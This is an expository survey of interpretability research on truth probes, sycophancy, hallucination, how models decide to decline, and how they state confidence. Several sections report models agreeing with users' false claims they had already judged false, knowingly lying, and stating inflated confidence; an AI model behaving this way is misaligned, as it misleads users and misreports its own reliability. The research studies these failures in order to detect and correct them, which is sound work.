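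Because the model agrees with the user in both examples, a probe can only separate them by detecting whether the answer departs from the one the model gave when asked alone. This makes the dataset a much stricter test than one that compares agreement with disagreement. The model's sycophancy rate in this setting was low, at 8.5%.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, but their AUROC on sycophantic lying was only about 0.55. They also did badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, including sycophantic lying, so the activations contained the information needed to tell true from false.

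The low score on sycophantic lying could have at least two explanations. The model may represent its answer as false, but along a different direction from the one it uses for plain facts. Or it may not represent the answer as false at all, because an expert's opinion has changed which answer it favours. The second explanation is plausible because the model switched more often when it had been less confident in its original answer. Ying and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping only examples where the original answer had a probability above 0.5. They got similar results when they instead kept only examples where the original answer was correct. Neither filter rules out the possibility that apparent expertise changed the model's answer. Other researchers have also found good transfer from truth to sycophancy.

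Ying and colleagues then looked for the general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions each classified every dataset well, although they were perpendicular to one another. After removing these and other directions shared by several datasets, the researchers still found directions that were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest.

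Post-training appears to change how these directions relate. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth, using Llama models before and after post-training, and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for both base models, but only 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly during training. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and the four kinds used in training could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. They did not test whether undoing the separation makes a chat model less sycophantic, so the comparison can't establish that explanation.

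### Readable, but perhaps not used

To test whether a model uses the directions that probes find, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

Steering along directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The specific directions worked mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

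These effects were small, and they were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering did very little where the model favoured the wrong answer, so the specific directions strengthened existing preferences more than they corrected mistakes.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may only be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. The earlier probe along (1, 1) was a combination of this kind, since it added two unrelated signals. If later layers use only the first signal to answer factual questions, half of a push along (1, 1) doesn't affect those answers, and that half could do harm if the layers use the second signal for something else. A general direction could then help monitor several failures without causing any of them.

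The model may still use the general direction despite this result. The questions tested factual knowledge, which favours directions learned from factual statements, whereas the general direction also reflected the sycophancy data. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Marks and Tegmark's direction had large effects when their models judged a statement already in the prompt, but Ying and colleagues measured which answer a model would produce. A model could use one direction to judge statements and others to retrieve facts.

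### Whether truth probes detect hallucinations

Most of these experiments use facts that the model has learned. Hallucination is a harder case, because a model that generates a false birthday for Edwin Tarrow may have no correct date anywhere in its activations. A probe could then detect that the information is missing, but it couldn't compare the false date with the correct one.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in models' own answers. They used ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted every kind of error as a hallucination. The probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71, while one at the end of the exact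 answer reached 0.85. The best score based on the model's output probabilities was 0.75.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including ones where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Those errors resemble factual sycophancy in one respect, since the model can produce the correct answer but gives another.

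However, the probes did not reveal a general signal of error. A probe trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on others, but it rarely beat a simple measure based on output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. The apparent transfer in earlier studies may therefore have reflected the model's uncertainty about its next token, which can be measured without a probe.

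Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something, even if the result is false. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two, which they call an associated hallucination. A birthplace invented for an unknown person is an unassociated hallucination, because it doesn't draw on anything the model has learned about that person.

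To separate the two, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Probes then had to distinguish each type from correct answers:

| Signal | Associated, LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated, LLaMA-3-8B | Associated, Mistral-7B | Unassociated, Mistral-7B |
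|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

*The figures are AUROCs.*

The bottom row also connects hallucination with overconfidence in these two models. Their answer probabilities did not distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers, so anyone relying on those probabilities would trust both equally. Some of the similarity between the two comes from defining associated hallucinations as wrong answers that depend on the subject as strongly as correct ones do. But Cheang and colleagues also found the similarity in parts of the model that they hadn't used to sort the answers.

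Associated hallucinations made up 16% of the errors in LLaMA-3-8B, but they were more common for well-known subjects. Among the most popular third of subjects, 14% of answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. A probe could therefore score well on average and still miss many of the errors about well-known subjects.

Probes trained directly on hallucinations work better than the failures of transfer might suggest. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet check names, dates and citations in long answers by searching the web. They then trained a linear probe on the results to flag invented details as a model writes. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a measure of semantic uncertainty. It also reached 0.87 on medical questions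 and 0.86 on mathematics problems, neither of which was in its training data.

A stronger version of the detector, which also made small adjustments to the model, worked almost as well on text written by other models. The monitoring model only read that text, so the signal can't depend on the model having invented the detail itself. Detectors built on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because smaller models lack the facts they would need. Both results are consistent with a signal of whether a detail fits what the monitoring model has learned. Such a signal would miss associated errors, but Obeso and colleagues did not report results for those errors separately.

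The detectors still missed many hallucinations. When the threshold was set so that the linear probe wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine details in long answers, it caught about 65% of the invented ones. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long ones. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every detector it tested did no better than random guessing on unfamiliar data. It recommends targeting narrower kinds of hallucination, as Obeso and colleagues did with names, dates and citations.

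A truth signal is also unsuited to some intrinsic hallucinations (answers that depart from the document supplied with the question), because the document itself may be wrong. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering that makes models rely more on supplied text. The steering improved accuracy when the text contained newer information than the model had learned, but every steering method substantially reduced accuracy when the text was irrelevant or misleading.

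## Recognising what is known and deciding to answer

The model in the Tarrow example had no correct birthday to retrieve, so its mistake was to give a date instead of declining. Avoiding this kind of hallucination depends on whether the model registers that it lacks the answer and whether that makes it decline.

### A default towards declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of this choice in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a version of the model with 30 million features in place of the neurons in its feed-forward layers, and traced how these features influenced one another on particular prompts. They then tested their hypotheses by changing the features in the original model.

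One of their prompts concerned Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't know. When the model was simply continuing a text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". That was a reasonable guess, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. But when a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to the following steps:

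1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. The model therefore leans towards declining before it has considered the name.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that promote the names of sports.
4. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the features from the first two steps. This happens for Michael Jordan, so the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses them for Batkin, so the apology wins.

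A simple version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Let the push towards declining be

$$d = 1 - k$$

where $k$ is the strength of the "known" features, and suppose the model declines when $d$ is above 0.5. For Batkin, $k$ is 0 and $d$ is 1, so the model declines. For Jordan, $k$ is 0.9 and $d$ is 0.1, so it answers. A moderately familiar name with a $k$ of 0.6 gives a $d$ of 0.4, so the model answers here too, even if it can't retrieve the particular fact that the user wants.

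Lindsey and colleagues found a real case that fits this pattern. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. The model also declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, but it invented one when they activated the "known" features.

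The same intervention made the model assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the "known" features for Jordan sometimes produced answers such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to name Jordan's sport. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy example is a single case, so it doesn't establish how many hallucinations arise this way.

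### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. For each sparse autoencoder feature $j$, they then compared how often it was active on known and unknown names:

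$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name, to find features that worked for every type. They searched for "unknown" features in the same way, with the sign reversed. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers. One responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

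Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time. Adding the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented details about Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, it declined far less often. This is stronger evidence than the steering results because it shows that the model relies on the direction even when nothing is added. The vectors added in steering were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and their effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

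The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, before post-training taught it to decline. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that post-training connected refusal to an existing recognition signal.

That signal also affects whether the model can retrieve facts. In both Gemma models, certain attention heads carry a person's attributes from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. A model steered this way might decline to answer because it can no longer retrieve the fact, and not only because a separate decision about whether to answer has changed.

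A model may answer a question even when its activations contain a sign of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that Gemma 2B, an older chat model, had tried to answer. One feature, measured before the model wrote anything, separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to statements such as that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

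### Tests on newer models

Later studies have found recognition signals in many models, but these signals don't always lead a model to decline. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about famous, obscure and invented names. Probes separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused only twice and hedged once. Recognition was also a poor guide to accuracy. Under a strict grading rule, the largest model answered correctly every time for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none.

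In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B, a model trained to decline, along a familiarity direction in a single layer. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. Without steering, however, familiarity barely predicted which unknown athletes the model would decline to describe (AUROC of about 0.6), whereas activations in later layers predicted this well. This suggests that a later step also influences whether the model declines.

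Steering with a recognition feature has also failed. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found such a feature in Qwen3.6-27B, with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it alone did not improve the model's choice of when to decline. Silencing 200 features together had a much larger effect than silencing 200 random ones, but a check of the answers showed that the model was inventing more. For known names, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

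Not every model declines by default. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It attempted all 296 questions about earlier events and got 156 wrong. Its refusals had a recognisable internal pattern, but a search through 32,768 sparse autoencoder features found none that marked invented answers in general. This model seems to invent answers through its normal answering process when it lacks the relevant fact.

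That search covered one dictionary at one layer, so it could have missed such a marker. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder did extract directions associated with inventing facts about unknown names, and steering along them changed how models behaved (*Where Confabulation Lives*).

Whether a model answers or declines by default may depend on its post-training. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly, making it more like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3's developers trained their models to decline questions the models tended to get confidently wrong, whereas Qwen3's technical report describes no such step.

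The experiments on Qwen3-1.7B also separate the choice to decline from the knowledge itself, because the direction controlled how a response began but not whether the model had the fact. A strong push towards refusal made 97% of previously wrong answers begin with typical refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same result. A push the opposite way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of previously correct answers stayed correct.

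False recognition also occurs in recent commercial models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of invented names. These results don't show which features were active, but the account of Claude predicts that false recognition like this would lead to invented facts. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that some models often answer "unknown" when asked about obscure people, while others always produce a confident biography.

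Fame alone is a poor predictor of these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models questions about scientists that each had a right and a wrong candidate. One GPT model chose wrongly 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous, and 13.5% of the time otherwise. The paper instead attributes the errors to associations between a person and particular institutions, awards or fields. The Karpathy answer fits this explanation, since both Karpathy and the paper named in that answer are closely associated with deep learning. The answer also resembles the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues found hard to distinguish from correct recall.

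### Errors made despite knowledge

A model can also give a wrong answer when it is able to produce the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) developed a way to separate these errors from errors of ignorance, and tested it on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They collected six answers to each question from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, one by taking the most probable token at each step and five with some randomness. They classed the model as lacking the knowledge if all six answers were wrong and as having it if all six were right. They excluded the remaining questions, which were fewer than 6% of the total.

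They then repeated the questions that a model had always answered correctly, using different prompts. Some told the model to be truthful, some imitated ordinary or hesitant users, and one described a weak student who only needed to pass a test. They counted any error at this stage as a hallucination despite knowledge. For example, Llama first said Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. Depending on the model and the prompt, such errors occurred on about 4–6% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 7–14% of those in Natural Questions.

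To check the classification, Simhi and colleagues used steering. Steering adds no facts to a model, so it should correct an error only if the model already has the answer. For each group of errors, they steered 48 attention heads along the difference-in-means direction from hallucinated to correct answers. The table gives the share of errors that became correct answers on TriviaQA with ordinary, realistic prompts:

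| Model | Without the knowledge | Despite the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.7% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 18.5% |

Across all the kinds of prompt, steering corrected 13–21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of errors made without it. This difference supports the classification, but steering left most of the errors made despite knowledge uncorrected. The model had given the right answer six times under another prompt, so that answer may have been a close second choice, and a small intervention might have been enough to restore it without undoing a specific fault.

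Six wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. Orgad and colleagues found questions that a model answers correctly only occasionally, and such questions could account for some of the corrections in the "without the knowledge" group.

Although different prompts caused errors on largely different questions, in Llama a probe trained to detect these errors under one kind of prompt worked almost as well under the others. Simhi and colleagues take this as evidence of a common mechanism. But the probe read activations at the end of the answer, so it might have detected only that the answer was weakly supported, not why the model gave it instead of the right one.

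### Certainty as a separate question

Simhi and colleagues also sorted hallucinations by certainty, which gives four categories:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Lacks the knowledge** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic uncertainty across sampled answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated hallucinations from correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors a model made despite knowing the answer still counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

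These high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they were not just noise around the threshold. With Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. A system that declines to answer only when certainty is low would tend to miss them.

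Post-training appeared to make the problem worse. About 20% of hallucinations despite knowledge had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. These figures connect hallucination with overconfidence in token probabilities, but a model's stated confidence may behave differently.

### Which errors could share a mechanism with sycophancy

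Factual sycophancy resembles an error made despite knowledge. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) describes a test called HAUNT, in which models wrote true and false statements, judged which were which, and then responded to users who pressed them with misinformation. Models differed widely in how well they resisted, but some went along with claims they had already identified as false.

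A model that agrees with a claim it has just judged false is closer to lying than one that makes the polar bear error. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines lying as knowingly generating falsehoods to achieve some further objective, and hallucination as producing them unintentionally. It also reports that steering can identify and control deceptive behaviour. The model that agrees meets at least part of the definition of lying, although it may not be pursuing an objective. In the polar bear case, the prompt asked for the truth and gave the model no reason to mislead anyone. In both cases, the model had the knowledge but did not express it.

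They might therefore also share an internal process that lets another answer displace the right one. In sycophancy the other answer comes from the user, while in the polar bear case it may come from an association that the new wording happened to strengthen. If the same late components determined which answer the model gave in both cases, an intervention that favoured its original answer could reduce both failures.

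The results from *HACK* give only limited support to this idea. Its prompts contained no wrong answer for the model to agree with, and most of the errors occurred even without social pressure. For Llama on Natural Questions, the story about the weak student produced errors on 13.9% of known questions, while realistic prompts produced them on 10.6%. Most of these errors could come from unstable recall rather than deference. To test for a shared override, researchers could find a steering direction that corrects errors caused by rewording, then apply it to the same questions when a user insists on a wrong answer. They would also need to test the reverse and compare both results with those from random directions.

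Errors from ignorance can't involve this override, because the model has no correct answer to displace. In the Tarrow example, an intervention that protected the model's first answer would only have preserved the wrong date. Any mechanism that these errors share with sycophancy would have to be a different one, such as a general tendency to comply that makes a model less likely both to decline a question and to reject a user's claim.

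## How models produce statements of confidence

A model that lacks a fact can still express doubt about its answer, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain overconfidence. Some process in the model must also produce expressions of confidence such as "perhaps" or "99% certain".

### Doubt across answers and doubt in the wording

Ji and colleagues compared a model's semantic uncertainty, its wavering between answers that mean different things, with the verbal uncertainty that its answers expressed. They measured the wavering as the entropy across groups of sampled answers with the same meaning:

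$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. If a model assigns probability 0.5 to one birthday for Edwin Tarrow, 0.3 to another and 0.2 to a third, the semantic entropy is about 1.03.

A second language model scored the verbal uncertainty of each answer. For the questions whose answers scored highest and lowest, the researchers recorded the original model's activations at the last token of the question, before it began to answer. They defined the verbal-uncertainty direction as the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.

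In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the directions from three sets of factual questions were very similar from the middle layers on. Adding the direction made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets.

The correlation between the uncertainty a model expressed and its semantic entropy averaged only 0.28 to 0.34 in the three smaller models, and 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. A model can therefore give several different answers to a question and still state one of them without expressing doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but 0.05 on PopQA, whose subjects vary widely in fame. Refusals probably explain part of that drop, since Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions. A model that declines a question every time expresses great doubt, but its semantic entropy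 is low because its responses all mean the same thing.

A classifier that used both semantic and verbal uncertainty detected hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone in all nine model-dataset combinations. The gain was large for Mistral on PopQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and negligible for Llama on TriviaQA (0.792 to 0.797). Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mismatch between semantic and verbal uncertainty. But they counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so the verbal uncertainty score may also have helped by identifying questions that the model would decline. For each model, the gain was largest on PopQA, where the model declined most often.

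### What happens to the confident errors

Ji and colleagues then steered the models towards doubt when the classifier predicted a hallucination. The strength of the push was the gap between semantic and verbal uncertainty, so an answer that already expressed enough doubt received no push. Confident hallucinations fell by about 30% in relative terms, averaged over four models. The table shows what replaced them, as percentages of all questions:

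| Model | Confidently wrong | Wrong but hedged, after | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

*Before steering, practically every wrong answer was a confident one.*

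The models' share of correct answers fell slightly in every case, because the steering also made them decline some questions they would have answered correctly. Confident errors fell in Mistral mostly because the model declined to answer, and in Qwen mostly because its wrong answers now sounded doubtful. The steering therefore reduces hallucination only where it makes the model decline, and otherwise just makes wrong answers sound less confident.

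Some of the effect also came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. On TriviaQA, random vectors cut Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as far as the real direction did (19.0%). On the other two datasets, random vectors produced less than half of the real direction's reduction.

### A circuit that raises the stated number

Many applications ask a model to state its confidence as a number. The numbers from small models are often nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on which they got 16–29% of the questions right. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage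 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token probability. The token probabilities therefore reflected uncertainty that was missing from the stated confidence.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for the components that raise stated confidence. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99 in a separate turn. Whenever the answer was wrong, the researchers made a second version of the conversation that was identical except that the model gave the correct answer. For example, Qwen said that Henry Feilden's occupation was "architect", and the second version had "politician".

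To compare the two versions, they needed a measure of confidence that they could trace back through the model. They used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Their measure, the target-set logit difference, is the average logit of some high numbers minus that of some low ones:

$$\mathrm{TSLD} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

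Here $H$ is {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99}, $L$ is {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}, and $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$. If the logits average 14 for the high numbers and 4 for the low ones, the TSLD is 10. Because the TSLD is a difference, an intervention that lowers every logit by the same amount doesn't count as a drop in confidence. Changes in TSLD correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

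Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit only in errors where the model was confident in its own false answer and its confidence collapsed when the true answer was inserted instead. They used a fast approximation to patching to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to this difference in confidence. In Qwen, almost all of the most important components were feed-forward blocks in the last third of the layers. In Llama, they included two attention heads near the middle and several later feed-forward blocks. Some early blocks in Llama also ranked highly, but intervening on them individually had no effect.

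The circuit consists of the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total. Removing it eliminated 74–79% of the TSLD on PopQA and Natural Questions. That figure applies only to the selected errors, so it doesn't mean the circuit causes three quarters of all overconfidence. Largely the same components recurred across question sets. Eight of Qwen's top ten for PopQA were also in its top ten for both Natural Questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

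A further control changes how to interpret the swap. The researchers tried several replacements for Qwen's wrong answers on PopQA:

| Replacement | Example | Average change in TSLD |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.5 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.7 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount in every case. For these errors, the circuit responded to whether the answer was the one the model had given, and hardly at all to whether it was true. For some other errors, however, inserting the true answer raised confidence, and the circuit behind that increase shared none of its top ten components with the first circuit.

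### Low calibration error can hide an uninformative score

Zhao and colleagues next reduced the circuit's influence while the models rated their answers. For each of the top ten components, they computed the average difference between its output after the model's own wrong answer and its output after the true one. They then subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of that difference just before the model wrote its score. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) at the best strength they tried:

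| Dataset | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.570 → 0.020 |
| Natural Questions | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

The models had already given their answers, so their accuracy stayed the same and only the scores changed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure cut the error on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

An ECE near zero means little overconfidence on average, but the scores may still fail to separate right answers from wrong. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right. It could give every answer 20% confidence, or give 80% to 20 answers, 16 of them right, and 5% to the other 80, 4 of them right. Both sets of scores have an ECE of 0, but the AUROC is 0.5 for the uniform scores and about 0.88 for the others. Lowering every score towards the model's average accuracy can produce uniform scores.

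Zhao and colleagues did not measure AUROC, but they did report the Brier score, which is sensitive to this difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated confidence, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better. In the example, the uniform scores get 0.16 and the informative ones get 0.07.

For Llama on PopQA, steering improved the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Increasing $\alpha$ to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score to 0.161. Since the answers were the same, the stronger steering probably made the confidence scores less informative even as it brought their average closer to the model's actual accuracy.

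Platt scaling, which does not use the model's internals, can also achieve a low ECE. It uses examples with known answers to fit a simple curve that converts stated scores into better-calibrated ones, and it reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. Such a curve normally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so it brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy on average without improving the model's ability to spot its own mistakes. The steering results are therefore stronger evidence that the circuit controls the stated number than that it assesses the answer.

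### A judgement stored before anyone asks

A model might assess its answer only when asked for a score, or it might form a judgement as it finishes the answer and retrieve that judgement later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, mostly on TriviaQA. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then instructions to choose a confidence level such as "Almost certain". Information in a transformer only flows forwards, so activations at the line break can't reflect the instructions that follow.

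Those activations still affected the score. Steering at the line break changed stated confidence most in layers 21–25, and steering at the final token of the prompt changed it most in layers 30–35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also found that copying line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions left confidence largely unchanged. The activations therefore probably held more than the content of the answer.

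To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

- When the final position could not attend to the question or answer, the digit changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control.
- When it could not attend to the line break, the digit changed in about 21% of cases.
- When the line break could not attend to the answer, the digit changed in about 20% of cases, and the effect came from earlier layers.

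The evidence therefore favours a stored judgement, which the model forms from the answer and retrieves when it writes the score. The effects are modest, though. With the longer prompt, blocking the link between the line break and the score had no effect, possibly because the information travelled through the instructions in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard the route through the line break as the main one, but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and, with some exceptions, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

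The stored judgement contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Still, the model's stated confidence was no better at identifying right answers than the average token probability (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

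Their account could fit with the circuit Zhao and colleagues found. That circuit acts at the final position, where the model writes the number, so it may be the stage that converts a stored judgement into an inflated score. But the two studies examined different models, so the connection is still a guess.

### Better information than the model reports

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a more accurate estimate of a model's chances of being right inside models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. They measured each model's accuracy on every question by having it answer 50 times, and trained a probe to predict that accuracy from activations before the model answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a 0.80 correlation with measured accuracy. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated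 when asked only to rate its chances.

The two probes' directions had a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. As with truth directions, a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence that two signals are separate. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared a set of ten accuracy directions with a set of ten confidence directions. The two sets were about as far apart as random sets, but this comparison has the same weakness.

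Their steering results are more informative. For each question, they steered the model's stated confidence towards the accuracy probe's prediction. On a set of mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. Because each question has its own target, this method can raise some confidence scores and lower others, which steering every answer by the same amount can't do. The activations evidently contain a usable estimate of accuracy. But the estimate was extracted by a probe trained on graded answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it without steering.

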